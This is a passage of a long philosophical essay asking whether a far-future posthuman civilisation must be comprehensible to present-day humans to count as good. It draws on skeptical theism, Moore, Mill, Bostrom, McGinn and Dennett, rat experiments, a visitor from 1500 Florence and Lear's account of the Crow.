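# Must a far-future civilisation be comprehensible to us to count as good?

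## The question, and what "comprehensible" and "good" mean in it

People usually judge an imagined distant future by whether they can recognise what is good in it. The comprehensibility requirement is the corresponding claim that a future counts as good only if present-day humans can understand what is good in it. The claim belongs to ethics, because it affects which futures are worth working towards, and to metaethics, the study of what value is and how we know about it. Similar views are easy to find. The essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, for example, holds that keeping humanity human should in some ways be as central to planning for the far future as preventing extinction. It describes the ruins of Pompeii, where graffiti, barstools and a tiled warning about the dog make the dead feel close to us.

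Suppose that a million years from now, the members of a civilisation descended from ours spend most of their lives on an activity, X, for which no present human has a concept. A visitor from our time might mistake parts of X for music, research, worship, sport or love, but it is none of these. The older goods are still available, and some people there listen to Bach, but they would give up Bach and everything else we know before they gave up X. Nobody has forced them into it or deceived them about it. We can't tell from this description whether X deserves their devotion.

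A forum post, *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, discusses a similar case. Present-day people watch videos from a world in which humanity has spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings", and the videos mostly make no sense to them. Videos from a world in which alien AI systems had replaced everyone would make no sense either, so the post considers the worry that we would have no reason to prefer one world to the other. Its first reply is that some present projects, such as research and friendship, would continue in the human world in ways a viewer could notice. X is a harder case because it continues nothing that a viewer could notice.

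The devotion of X's practitioners is not enough to show that X is good. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a paperclipper, an imagined agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. A universe full of paperclips would satisfy it completely, but few people would call that universe wonderful. If we knew only that the inhabitants of a distant world had what they wanted, we could not tell whether that was something like X or something like paperclips.

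### The argument against the requirement

The argument starts from creatures simpler than us. Some of its steps are empirical, some are about value, and one is about evidence.

1. Simpler creatures, such as amoebas and rats, could not have named the goods that humans enjoy, such as music, friendship and science. (Empirical.)
2. Those human goods are really good. (Value.)
3. So something can be good even though a given creature has no way of conceiving it. (Value; follows from 1 and 2.)
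4. Beings in the far future may have capacities as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a rat's. (Empirical.)
5. New capacities can open up new goods. (Value.)
6. So a far future may contain goods that we cannot conceive. (Mixed; follows from 3, 4 and 5.)
7. If it did contain them, we would probably look at it and see nothing good. (Empirical.)
8. Failing to see a thing is evidence that it is absent only if we would probably have seen it had it been there. (A principle about evidence.)
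9. So our failure to see good in a future is no evidence against it. (Conclusion.)

Biology and psychology can support or undermine steps 1, 4 and 7, but they cannot settle steps 2 and 5. A person might accept everything a zoologist reports about rats and still think that friendship is good only for creatures like us, and therefore that the rat overlooked nothing relevant to it.

Philosophers of religion have examined step 8 closely, in a debate set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*. Skeptical theists hold that humans should not expect to grasp all of God's reasons, so our failure to find a justification for some terrible suffering does not show that there is none. They call the opposing inference a "noseeum" inference, after an insect usually too small to see. Stephen Wykstra, who revived skeptical theism in 1984, proposed a family of principles against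 such inferences. In a simple version, a person can reasonably believe *p* on the basis of *q* only if it is reasonable to think that, had *p* been false, *q* would probably have been different. Suppose a doctor drops a needle, looks at it and announces that it is free of bacteria. The announcement is unreasonable, because a contaminated needle would have looked the same. Similarly, if a worthless X and an excellent X would look equally blank to us, X's looking blank does not justify believing that it is worthless.

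Someone might also reach that belief by induction, without relying on how X looks, by arguing that every good we know of has certain features and X has none of them. The encyclopedia compares the corresponding argument about God to a gardener's reasoning about peppers. A gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper and seen none flower in early spring may fairly conclude that no hot pepper does, but not if she has grown only habaneros. Michael Bergmann, a skeptical theist, holds that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are, because nobody has sampled them at random or surveyed the full range. He does not claim that they are unrepresentative.

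The parallel with religion is imperfect in two ways. A skeptical theist needs the hidden good to outweigh an evil that everyone can see, whereas X has no visible evil. But the theist's God would have the knowledge and the motive to arrange for hidden goods, and nothing guarantees that a million years of change will produce them.

The word "no" in step 9 is also too strong. Suppose we start by giving X a 50 per cent chance of being good, and let *g* be the probability that we would notice the good in X if it were there. Assume that we would never see good in X if it had none. If we look and see no good, the probability that X is good becomes (1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*). That is about 9 per cent if *g* is 0.9, so our failure to see good counts heavily against X, but about 47 per cent if *g* is 0.1, so the failure hardly matters. It counts for nothing only when *g* is zero. The figures are invented,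 but they show that the strength of the argument depends on how likely we would be to notice the good in question.

### Three readings of the requirement

On the constitutive reading, being understandable to us is part of what makes a future good. If no present-day human can understand what is good in X, then X is not good, however its practitioners feel about it. On the evidential reading, X could be good even if we don't understand it, but we are entitled to believe that it is good only if we do. On the practical reading, X could be good, and we could even have grounds for thinking so, without being able to understand what is good in it, but we would then have no reason to bring about a future devoted to X.

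G. E. Moore accepted the evidential reading, or something very close to it, and rejected the constitutive one. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he allows that the best possible state of things may consist entirely of "qualities which we cannot even imagine". His reason is a principle he calls organic unity, that the value of a whole is neither equal nor proportional to the sum of the values of its parts. A whole that leaves out some good things may therefore be better than one that includes them all, and the best whole might include none of the goods that humans know. Moore thinks nobody is entitled to assert that this is so, because we cannot compare the value of two things unless both are before our minds. But he also thinks nobody is entitled to rule it out. His test for value is to imagine a thing existing in isolation and ask whether its existence would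 be good, and we cannot apply that test to X because we have nothing to imagine. He therefore confines his search to wholes made of known elements. Among the things "which we know or can imagine", he puts personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty far above the rest.

Moore's position is compatible with every step of the numbered argument. Its conclusion is that our inability to see the good in X gives us no reason to think X worthless. A defender of the evidential reading can agree, and add that this inability gives us no reason to think X good either. David Roden's *Posthuman Life* similarly argues that because we are not posthuman, we cannot anticipate how posthumans will assess the world, and that any ethical judgement of their future has to take account of that ignorance.

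Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being whose capacity for staying healthy, thinking or feeling is far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He sorts the objections to a posthuman future into levels. Some critics hold that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones. Others could grant that posthuman lives would be as good or better, but still hold that it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans. Bostrom rejects both objections. But a critic who made the second objection because posthuman goods would be closed to us would accept the practical reading while rejecting the constitutive one.

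### Four grades of comprehension

Understanding comes in degrees. Bostrom's paper illustrates the easier ones with a story about a person who gradually becomes posthuman. At first the person has a healthier body and a clearer mind, and takes up the saxophone in a jazz band. By the age of 170 they play a game that combines dance, humour, virtual reality and mental faculties that humans lack. Beyond that point, Bostrom writes, our ability to imagine such a life concretely "trails off".

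| Grade | Example | What the requirement excludes if set at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We can picture it now | Playing the saxophone with a clearer mind | Everything except improved versions of familiar lives |
| 2. We could follow an explanation | The 170-year-old's game, at least in outline | Whatever nobody could explain to an able present-day human |
| 3. We could grasp it after growth | X, if enough learning would reveal its worth | Only what no learning, long life or enhancement would reveal to us |
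| 4. We could never grasp it while remaining anything like ourselves | X, if no such learning would help | Nothing |

The requirement is very strict at grade 1, where it would rule out much of what Bostrom hopes for. It is lax at grade 3, where a future is acceptable if its goods are comprehensible after growth, meaning that we cannot understand them now but could if we learned, lived or were enhanced enough. At grade 4 there is no requirement. Two people can therefore agree that a good future must make sense to us and still disagree about nearly every possible future.

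The post about videos from the future describes what growth might involve. To judge that world properly, a viewer might work through the decisions that produced it, in the order its inhabitants made them, hearing the arguments for each decision, becoming clever enough to follow them, and trying some of the relevant experiences. This might take a million years. Even then, according to the post, a viewer who had grown up apart from the beings in the videos might still find their world empty, and might think other ways their own solitary development could have gone were silly too. So whether X belongs at grade 3 may depend on which path of growth we mean.

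The border between grades 3 and 4 is vague for another reason. With enough enhancement, almost any mind could understand almost anything, but at some point it would no longer be recognisably the same mind. If the requirement allows unlimited enhancement, it excludes almost nothing, so a defender who wants it to exclude more has to set a limit and explain why it falls there.

We can also have evidence that something is good without grasping what is good about it. A commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?* points out that we can infer that a rat enjoys rewarding brain stimulation without knowing what the experience is like for the rat. It behaves as though it wants more, and its brain chemistry resembles that of a happy human. The four grades concern grasping what is good in X. The evidential and practical readings cover whether indirect evidence like this could be enough instead.

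### What "good" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains value for its own sake through a chain of questions. Someone who says that it is good to help people in need is asked why, and answers that it is good for needs to be met. Asked why again, they answer that this brings pleasure. Eventually they reach something whose goodness does not derive from anything else, and this kind of value is called final value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate it from intrinsic value in a narrower sense, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. On this distinction, something could have final value partly because of its history or its relations to other things.

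X poses a problem only if people value it for its own sake. If they valued it merely as a means to pleasure, we could understand why without knowing what it was, much as we can understand why people take a drug without knowing any chemistry.

How new X is depends partly on how broadly we describe goods. William Frankena listed things that philosophers have thought good in themselves, including life, pleasure, knowledge, love, achievement, freedom, and "adventure and novelty". He left out communion with God because he thought "knowledge" and "love" already covered it. Someone might likewise classify X as an "achievement" and call it comprehensible, but we would still know very little about why its practitioners prefer it to every other achievement.

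A thing can also be good for someone without being good as such. The encyclopedia's example is a healthy villain. His health is good for him because it is in his interest, but one might deny that it makes the world better, or even think that it makes the world worse. A life or a civilisation is flourishing when it goes well for those who live it, whatever that consists in. X might make its practitioners flourish without making the world as a whole better. Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds of goodness are related. Abma explains in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* that some take final value to be a matter of benefiting someone, some take it to be a matter of being good as such, and others think that both kinds exist.

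Theories of value also differ over where goodness comes from. On attitude-dependent theories, something is good because of how some valuer, actual or idealised, would respond to it, whereas on attitude-independent theories, some things are good whether or not anyone would ever value them. An attitude-dependent theory does not by itself favour the comprehensibility requirement, since the relevant valuers might be X's practitioners, or us after a million years of growth, rather than us as we are now.

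Disputes about alien goods quickly reach this division, as the discussion under *Morally valuable post-human futures?* shows. The post proposes valuing other minds to the extent that their experience resembles human experience. A commenter imagines a species that has never known love, friendship or humour. If one member invented them, the others would see no value in them, and the commenter is convinced that they would be mistaken. The poster, a moral anti-realist, answers that such beings would disagree with human values but that nobody could show them to be objectively wrong. The commenter then asks whether the poster would say the same of aliens who saw nothing bad in the torture of humans because they had never felt anything like it.

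## The comparison with amoebas, rats and chimpanzees

The most familiar form of the argument against the comprehensibility requirement is a thought experiment in which we ask an amoeba or a rat what it would like to see on Earth. The amoeba would have no answer, and the rat might want more food and fewer cats. Neither would ask for music, friendship or science, and we may be just as badly placed to say what the far future should contain.

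Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, gave a more structured version in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggesting that value may have emerged in steps. The universe began as plasma. Complex life came later and may have had some value in itself. Then came consciousness, with pleasure and pain, which fish may already have had in the Silurian period, over 400 million years ago. Justice and moral thought came later still, although some apes seem to have a trace of them, since they get annoyed at unfair treatment. Sandberg sees no reason why the process should stop with us. The next kind of value might arrive in 100 million years and matter more than all the earlier kinds together, and others might follow it. On this view, we might be like a primordial slime that thinks photosynthesis is the greatest value there is and doesn't know that consciousness is possible.

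Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael* (1992) tells a similar story as a joke. Half a billion years ago, an anthropologist interviews a blob in the shallows of the sea. The blob insists that its people accept nothing without observation and logic. It recounts a history that starts with the birth of the universe, continues through slimes and algae, and culminates in jellyfish. The blob doesn't know the word "land" and describes the shore as the lip of the bowl that holds the sea.

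The blob is wrong to think that history ends with jellyfish, but learning this would not tell it whether what came next was any better. Sandberg's steps have a related weakness. Humans drew up the list, so it contains only kinds of value that humans can recognise and puts humans at the top. Three or four steps chosen this way are too few to support a forecast. Sandberg doesn't offer one, and says only that further kinds of value might exist.

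Bostrom (2003) argues in *Transhumanist Values* that, just as chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions, philosophies or the subtleties of human relationships, humans may be unable to form a realistic intuitive picture of posthuman life. He attributes this to limited brainpower rather than a logical barrier. Finite sentences in our own language might be able to express all posthuman ideas, but we would fail to grasp them for the same reason that we can't visualise a 200-dimensional sphere, or read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. The goods Bostrom has in mind therefore seem to be ones we could understand with more brainpower.

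In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that there may be features of the world we could never understand, just as a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency. His subject is moral standing, or how much a being's interests count for its own sake, rather than how good a future is. Turtles may deserve some consideration because they feel pleasure and pain, and humans may deserve more because they can also consider ethical norms and follow them. Some later being might have a higher standing than ours because of a further property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that we lack and cannot envisage. Someone who thinks that only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can reject Z, but someone who already thinks that several things matter has no clear reason to believe that humans possess all of them. The same reasoning applies to final value, or what is good for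 its own sake. Someone who already counts knowledge, love and beauty as final goods has to explain why there are no others unknown to us.

### Creatures with no values and creatures with narrow ones

An amoeba moves towards some chemicals and away from others. Receptors on its surface detect which side has more of a substance, and the cell pushes out an extension in that direction. Friedrich Nietzsche thought this reaching expressed a drive to grow and dominate. Nautilus' *The Humble Amoeba Is Smarter Than You Think* (2026), an interview with the biologist Nicholas Money, notes that science has not established whether the amoeba has such a drive.

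If the amoeba has no values, its failure to ask for music is not a mistake, because it has no standard by which to judge music. The case shows that value can appear in a world that once contained nobody who valued anything. A defender of the comprehensibility requirement can easily accept this, because the requirement concerns what present-day humans can understand, and we, unlike the amoeba, have values.

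A rat has preferences, and experimenters can measure them. John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues (1975), in *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, gave rats two levers, one for root beer and one for Collins mix, a sweet lemon drink. Each rat could make only a fixed number of presses a day, which served as its budget. The experimenters then changed the "prices" by giving less root beer and more Collins mix for each press, and they adjusted the budget so that the rat could still have bought its old combination. The rats shifted towards Collins mix. So a rat weighs one good against another, consistently enough for an economist to draw a demand curve.

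Rats also want things that are closer to the goods on the argument's list. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a tube that opened only from the outside. Most free rats learned to open it, but they did not keep opening tubes that were empty or held a toy. When a second tube contained chocolate, the rats opened both and often left some chocolate for the cagemate. Critics replied that the rats may have wanted company and been indifferent to the cagemate's distress. On either interpretation, rats value one another's company, so friendship is less foreign to them than the argument implies.

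The rat makes a better comparison than the amoeba because it would judge things by a standard. If we showed it a granary and a concert hall, it would sensibly choose the granary, which contains things that are good for rats. It would go wrong only if it concluded that nothing good happens in concert halls because nothing there appeals to it. According to the argument, we might make the same mistake about X, the activity that fills the lives of our imagined descendants.

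However, a creature similar enough to us to make this mistake is also similar enough to recognise some of what is good in our lives. A rat in a human home could find food, warmth and company there, though it would not understand what the books are for. A chimpanzee would recognise more, including play and affection. By analogy, we should expect to recognise some of the good in a posthuman world and miss the rest. The animal cases give much less support to the idea of a good future in which we would recognise nothing. Our descendants would have to abandon every older good, whereas humans continued to value food and company after they discovered music.

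### Mill's competent judges

The argument assumes that human goods really are good and don't merely seem so to humans. John Stuart Mill offered a way to defend such a claim in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, and not out of a sense of duty, then that pleasure is more desirable. If they would choose it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, Mill calls it superior in quality. He observes that few people would agree to become an animal in return for a full supply of an animal's pleasures. He concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only one side of the question.

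Mill's test is hard to apply even to rats. Humans know what it is like for a human to eat, rest and keep warm, but no human has been a rat. A rat explores the world largely with its nose and whiskers, and we may be unable to experience some of its pleasures. So although a human can compare the pleasure of reading with the pleasure a human gets from eating, no human can really compare a human life with a rat's.

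Nobody can yet compare a human life with a posthuman one either, because we know only the human one. A posthuman who had once been human might remember her earlier life, which would make her a better judge of the two than we are of human and rat lives. But she might remember enjoying Bach without still being able to enjoy him. Mill described the capacity for nobler feelings as a tender plant that easily dies, and thought that people who settle for lower pleasures have often lost the ability to enjoy higher ones. Someone suspicious of posthumans could say that they have suffered a similar loss, so their contempt for our pleasures doesn't prove that those pleasures are lower.

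A qualified judge would therefore need the new capacities without having lost the old ones. Some of X's practitioners might meet this condition, because they still listen to Bach and would give him up before they gave up X. If they enjoy Bach as much as we do, and nobody has engineered them to prefer X, then their preference is the evidence Mill asks for that X is better than Bach, although we still wouldn't know what is good about X. But we can't consult these judges, because they are hypothetical people living a million years from now.

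### Whether humans have crossed a threshold

The comparison may be fair to rats, but the physicist David Deutsch thinks no being could be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a rat's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" and compares them to computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a few jobs. But a machine that can carry out a small set of basic operations, and has enough memory, can compute anything that any other computer can. Later machines are only faster and hold more data. Deutsch believes that human thought has crossed a similar threshold, so we can create any explanation that any being could. On his view, rats never crossed it and there is no second threshold for posthumans to cross, so we could understand anything posthumans understood if we had enough time and machines to supply the extra speed and memory.

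If Deutsch is right, we could understand any explanation given enough time and help, but we might need an enormous amount of both. A posthuman idea that would take an unaided human ten thousand years to work through would be out of reach for everyone now alive. Bostrom says something similar about brainpower, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. Neither gives us any reason to expect that a present-day human who looked at X would see what is good in it.

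Explaining a good is also different from appreciating it. A physicist deaf from birth could learn everything about the acoustics of a string quartet and still not know what it is like to hear one. If appreciating X takes a sense or an emotion that we lack, even a perfect explanation of X might leave us in the physicist's position.

Oderberg (2014), in *Could there be a superhuman species?*, gives a different reason for denying that anything embodied could be superior to us in kind. He follows Aristotle in defining a human being as a rational animal, so he counts any animal capable of abstract thought as one of us, whatever it looks like. His example is Glog, which has three heads full of liquid hydrogen, seventeen sense organs and a clay body, and feeds on helium through a glass tube. Oderberg argues that because Glog can reason, it will also have a language, order its priorities, wonder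 about its own mortality and try to talk to us. On his view, if we couldn't translate what it said, the obstacle would be technical.

He then turns to beings that are stronger, cleverer or longer-lived than we are. They differ from us only in degree, and he appeals to a medieval maxim that differences of degree never make a new species. A being superior to us in kind would have to lack a body, like an angel, or lack both a body and step-by-step reasoning, like God as traditionally conceived. No technology could produce either. Even a person whose mind had moved into a computer would need something that worked like a body to perceive and act.

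If posthumans must have plans and puzzles of their own, we would recognise the general shape of their lives, whereas a rat cannot recognise the shape of ours because it has no plan of life. But belonging to the same kind does not guarantee much understanding, as a baby understands nothing of its mother's work. Oderberg allows that some of Glog's experiences may be so unlike ours that we could not discuss them with it, and that we might not be clever enough to decipher its language. Either limit could prevent us from seeing what is good in X. Not everyone accepts Oderberg's maxim, either. Schwitzgebel suggests that a being might have so much more of some relevant capacity than we do that the difference would become one of kind.

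The opposite view is that some things will always be closed to human minds. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn (1989) calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He argues that minds are biological products and, like bodies, suit some tasks better than others. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and we can grasp some that a monkey cannot, such as the property of being an electron. It would be surprising if everything were open to us. He adds that a property we cannot grasp is no less real, just as the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the colours. He thinks the property of the brain that explains consciousness is closed to us. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) group him with Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel, who all hold that some truths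 will always be beyond us. On this view, our brains evolved to handle the practical problems of our ancestors' surroundings, and there is no reason to expect them to be able to answer every question about the universe.

Daniel Dennett replied to McGinn in a review, *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991). He accepts that some phenomena may be forever beyond human understanding, but he thinks McGinn gave up on consciousness without looking properly at the science. An unaided human brain can't do long division, but most of us can do it with pencil and paper, and language extends our abilities further than any other tool. Chomsky and Fodor have claimed that we can understand any grammatical sentence. If so, Dennett asks, why couldn't we understand the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness? He also thinks the monkey is a poor example of closure, because it can't understand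 questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". A good example would be a creature that understood a question but could never understand the answer.

That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims to understand the question about consciousness, but the argument about the far future doesn't need such a creature. A rat that hears a violin isn't baffled about what makes music good. We might likewise not notice if we were missing a whole kind of value, so our lack of bafflement doesn't show that our list of goods is complete. Still, Dennett has identified a real difference between us and the monkey. We can ask whether our list is complete, and we can try to find out by building tools, questioning other people and perhaps altering our own minds. A rat can't do any of this, so our ignorance need not be as permanent as a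 rat's.

McGinn's clearest cases concern experience. He says that a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and that humans cannot conceive of what bats experience when they find their way by echo. Dennett complains that McGinn simply assumes this. But Oderberg, who argues that no embodied being could be superior to us in kind, also allows that some experiences may be impossible to share. So if humans have a permanent limit, it seems more likely to concern what we can perceive or feel than what we can explain.

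The electron example has a further limitation. Electrons exist whether or not anyone has a concept of them or cares about them. McGinn's argument carries over directly to goods only if the same is true of goods, as attitude-independent theories of value hold. Someone who thinks value depends on how valuers respond would need a different argument for goods beyond our comprehension.

### The rat could not have foreseen laboratories either

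The argument's list of goods is selective because it leaves out the evils that new capacities have also made possible. A rat could not have foreseen music, factory farms, or laboratories where people breed rats to give them diseases. Humans can feel humiliated, dread a death that is decades away, and torture a prisoner by threatening his children. If a far future may contain goods that we cannot conceive of, it may also contain such evils, and we might see them without recognising that anything was wrong.

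This objection refutes a hopeful conclusion that people may be tempted to draw, that the far future will probably be wonderful in ways we can't imagine. What a creature can't understand may also be of little value. Schwitzgebel's turtle can't understand cryptocurrency, for example, but many people who do understand it doubt that it has done the world much good. The objection doesn't refute the original argument, which concluded only that our failure to see good in a future is no evidence against it.

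We can add the possibility of hidden evils to the earlier calculation about X. Suppose we start out thinking that X is equally likely to be excellent, worthless or terrible. Let *g* again be our chance of noticing the good if X were excellent, and *b* our chance of noticing the evil if X were terrible. Assume also that we never see good or evil that isn't there. If we see neither, the probability that X is excellent becomes (1 − *g*)/(3 − *g* − *b*), and the probability that it is terrible becomes (1 − *b*)/(3 − *g* − *b*). If *g* and *b* are both 0.1, each of these probabilities is about 32 per cent, barely below the one third we started with.

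But *g* and *b* may not be equal. A rat could not have foreseen a laboratory, but if we put it in one, it would recognise the confinement and the pain. Sandberg suggests that even Silurian fish may have felt pain. If so, pain is much older than humanity, and it might remain recognisable long after us. Suppose we are good at spotting old evils and bad at spotting new goods, so that *b* is 0.6 and *g* is still 0.1. The probability that X is excellent then rises to about 39 per cent, and the probability that it is terrible falls to about 17 per cent. These figures are again invented, and they depend on the assumption that most terrible futures would be terrible in familiar ways, and that we could recognise pain in beings whose bodies and behaviour were nothing like ours. If the evils were new, we might fail to recognise them, as a rat fails to recognise humiliation.

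An optimist might say that intelligent beings don't acquire new goods and evils at random, because they look for new experiences, keep the ones they like and try to get rid of the rest. This is a reasonable ground for hope about the beings who make the choices, but less so about everyone else. People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat, and the animals on those farms suffer as a result.

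Writers who agree that we know very little about posthuman value draw different conclusions. Sandberg says that we have no clue how the universe ought to be organised to maximise value. *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (Holm 2016) concludes that it is close to impossible to assess whether a posthuman future is ethically desirable. Bostrom treats the possibility of something very precious beyond the human range as a reason to explore, carefully and incrementally. An essay in the online magazine Berfrois compares applying our ethics to a future inhuman society to applying it to lions, and claims that we can say nothing interesting about such societies. The essay nevertheless holds, independently of the comparison with lions, that being human has a moral value beyond happiness.

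### Whether humans are good from the rat's side

We could ask whether the arrival of humans has been good for rats, instead of asking what a rat would like to see on Earth. Human ships carried rats to most of the world, and human grain stores and sewers feed them, but humans also trap them, poison them and experiment on them. A rat that could judge the overall effect would count food, shelter, fear and pain, but not human music, which does nothing for rats.

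Such a rat might decide that the world would have been better for rats without us, and it might be right. It would not have overlooked anything relevant to that question. The rat looks short-sighted in the original story because we tend to confuse what is good for the rat with what is good as such. If music makes the world better, the rat has missed something about the world, but nothing that would improve its own life. It is not obvious that the rat had any reason to hope that we would exist.

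Sandberg's slime takes photosynthesis for the greatest value there is. The book chapter *Volumes, Part II* recounts how photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to the planet's first inhabitants. Some of their relatives, the anaerobic bacteria, now survive only where oxygen does not reach them, while nearly every living animal depends on it. Bacteria probably have no interests, so perhaps nobody lost anything that mattered. But if those first inhabitants had been able to suffer, this change, which helped make human life possible, would have been among the worst catastrophes in history.

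We could be in the rat's position if posthumans appeared while ordinary humans were still alive. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post imagines a mutation that turns cows into brilliant inventors who might rise up and trade places with us in the food chain. The commenter thinks it would be right to exterminate them or alter their genes, and wrong to create AI systems that might exceed us in a similar way. This harsh conclusion gives no weight to what the cows' lives might be like for the cows. But someone who accepts only the practical reading of the comprehensibility requirement could believe that those lives would be excellent, even in ways humans could never grasp, and still deny that we have any reason to bring them about.

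In one respect, the rat is the wrong animal for this comparison, because rats are our cousins and not our ancestors. Our last common ancestor was a small mammal that lived something like 80 or 90 million years ago, and no human ever harmed it. Its descendants include both the scientist in the laboratory and the rat in the cage. If that animal could have cared about its distant descendants, it would have had a stake in the scientist's music and friendships that a modern rat does not have, and an equal stake in what happens to the rat. We may turn out to be in both positions, as the ancestors of posthumans and as creatures who have to live alongside them.

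## What people in the past could have understood of later good

A rat's inability to appreciate music may tell us little about our own limits, because rat and human minds are so different. History offers a closer comparison, since the people judging and the people being judged are all human. We can ask how much someone from an earlier century would have understood of the goods people enjoy now, and we know how things turned out, which we don't know about posthumans.

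### A visitor from 1500

Suppose a literate, devout and clever cloth merchant from Florence in 1500 arrives in the present. We show him vaccination, religious toleration, abstract art and same-sex marriage, which many people now count as good.

Vaccination is the easiest example for the merchant to understand. He has probably lost relatives to disease, and he can picture a city where children rarely die. The method needs only a little explanation. He may know that people who survive smallpox rarely catch it again, so we could tell him that a mild infection caught from cows gives the same protection, as Edward Jenner showed in 1796. He might find this disgusting or suspect witchcraft, but vaccination is valuable as a means to something he already wants.

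Religious toleration is harder for the merchant to understand. He knows that Jews live under Christian rulers, so he can imagine people of different faiths in one city, but he can't see why a Christian ruler should leave heretics alone. Two years earlier, his city hanged the friar Girolamo Savonarola as a heretic and burned his body. Thomas Aquinas had argued in the thirteenth century that if rulers execute forgers, who corrupt only money, they have more reason to execute heretics, who corrupt the faith that gives life to the soul. Someone who accepts this argument would think that a tolerant state lets heretics lead its people to hell.

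Even so, Europeans of his time could imagine toleration. Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) describes an island whose founder let people choose their religion, though More later supported the burning of heretics when he was Lord Chancellor of England. The merchant could likewise follow an argument that toleration keeps the peace. But he would probably have to live for years among people who have freedom of conscience before he could value it for its own sake.

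Buyers of altarpieces in the merchant's day often specified in the contract how much gold and ultramarine the painter had to use. If the merchant saw one of Mark Rothko's canvases of blurred rectangles, he might admire the colour as he would admire a well-dyed cloth, but think the painting unfinished. Telling him that it has no subject would not make him see why people stand before it in silence. To understand that, he would have to look at a great many paintings, including some from the centuries between his time and Rothko's.

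A Florentine merchant in 1500 could picture same-sex marriage within a minute, because he knows what marriage and affection are. But his city had a magistracy, the Officers of the Night, to prosecute sodomy, and preachers had warned that God would punish the city for it. The merchant would think that a state that let two men marry was wicked and in danger. To see the good in such a marriage, he would have to rethink much of his religion and his idea of what marriage is for.

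| Example | What he could take in at once | Grade at which he could see the good | His first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Children who survive | 1 for the result, 2 for the method | Strange but welcome |
| Religious toleration | Several faiths in one city | 2 for peace, 3 for freedom of conscience | Evil |
| Abstract art | Colour and workmanship | 3 | Strange or silly |
| Same-sex marriage | Two men or two women sharing a home | 3 | Evil |

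Nothing in the table reaches grade 4, where no amount of learning would help. If a couple today could adopt a baby from 1500, the child would grow up as able as anyone else to value all four goods in the table. History can't give us an example of a human good that no human could grasp, so it supports the possibility of goods that are comprehensible after growth but provides almost no evidence about goods that would remain incomprehensible.

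The novelist Sylvia Engdahl would expect this result. In *The Future of Being Human*, she argues that the ancient Greeks could not have comprehended our way of living, but that if we met them as individuals we would find them much like ourselves. She thinks customs and technology change while human nature does not, so we would also have feelings in common with the people of the future. She expects few people to want to become a different kind of being. If she is right, our descendants will never differ from us more than we differ from the merchant, but if human nature does change, the merchant is a poor guide to them.

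The two items that the merchant calls evil also complicate the idea of comprehension. He isn't missing a concept or a sense that he needs to understand same-sex marriage, so a defender of the comprehensibility requirement might say that he understands it perfectly well and disagrees with us about it. But the requirement is about understanding what is good in a thing, and he can't do that here because his other beliefs stop him from counting it as good at all. Abstract art is closer to X, because he sees what is in front of him and can't tell why anyone would care.

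The earlier calculations about X assumed that we never see evil that isn't there, but the merchant sees it in two cases out of four. Suppose X is equally likely to be excellent or terrible, and that we would see evil in a terrible X 60 per cent of the time and, like the merchant, in an excellent X 50 per cent of the time. If X then looks evil to us, the probability that it is terrible is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 per cent, so its looking evil tells us very little. But the four examples include two famous controversies, and a fairer sample of present-day goods would contain more things like clean water and spectacles. If we would see evil in an excellent X only 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 86 per cent.

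People may also fail to ask for a good they would have welcomed. In an essay on future progress, Roots of Progress points out that people in 1800 did not feel poor. If they had food in the larder, water in the well and enough firewood for the winter, they thought they were doing fine, because they judged "enough" by what they had grown up with. Its list of what we may lack today includes a cure for cancer and an end to ageing. These are mostly old goods in larger amounts, and a farmer from 1800 would have wanted them as soon as someone described them. So when a rat or a person fails to name a later good, we can't infer that it was beyond their understanding.

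### The Crow after the buffalo

The merchant can go home to a world where his ideas about a good life still make sense. *Radical Hope* (2006), by the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, describes how the Crow, a nation of nomadic hunters in what is now Montana, lost such a world. In old age, their chief Plenty Coups (c. 1848–1932) told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but would not continue it past the disappearance of the buffalo. When the buffalo went away, he said, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened."

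Plenty Coups could have been describing depression. Lear sets that reading aside because it turns a statement about the world into one about a state of mind. He asks instead what would have to be the case for the statement to be true. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he calls the book a rigorous exercise in imagining what a man who was trying to tell the truth might have meant, and he doesn't claim to have discovered what Plenty Coups did mean.

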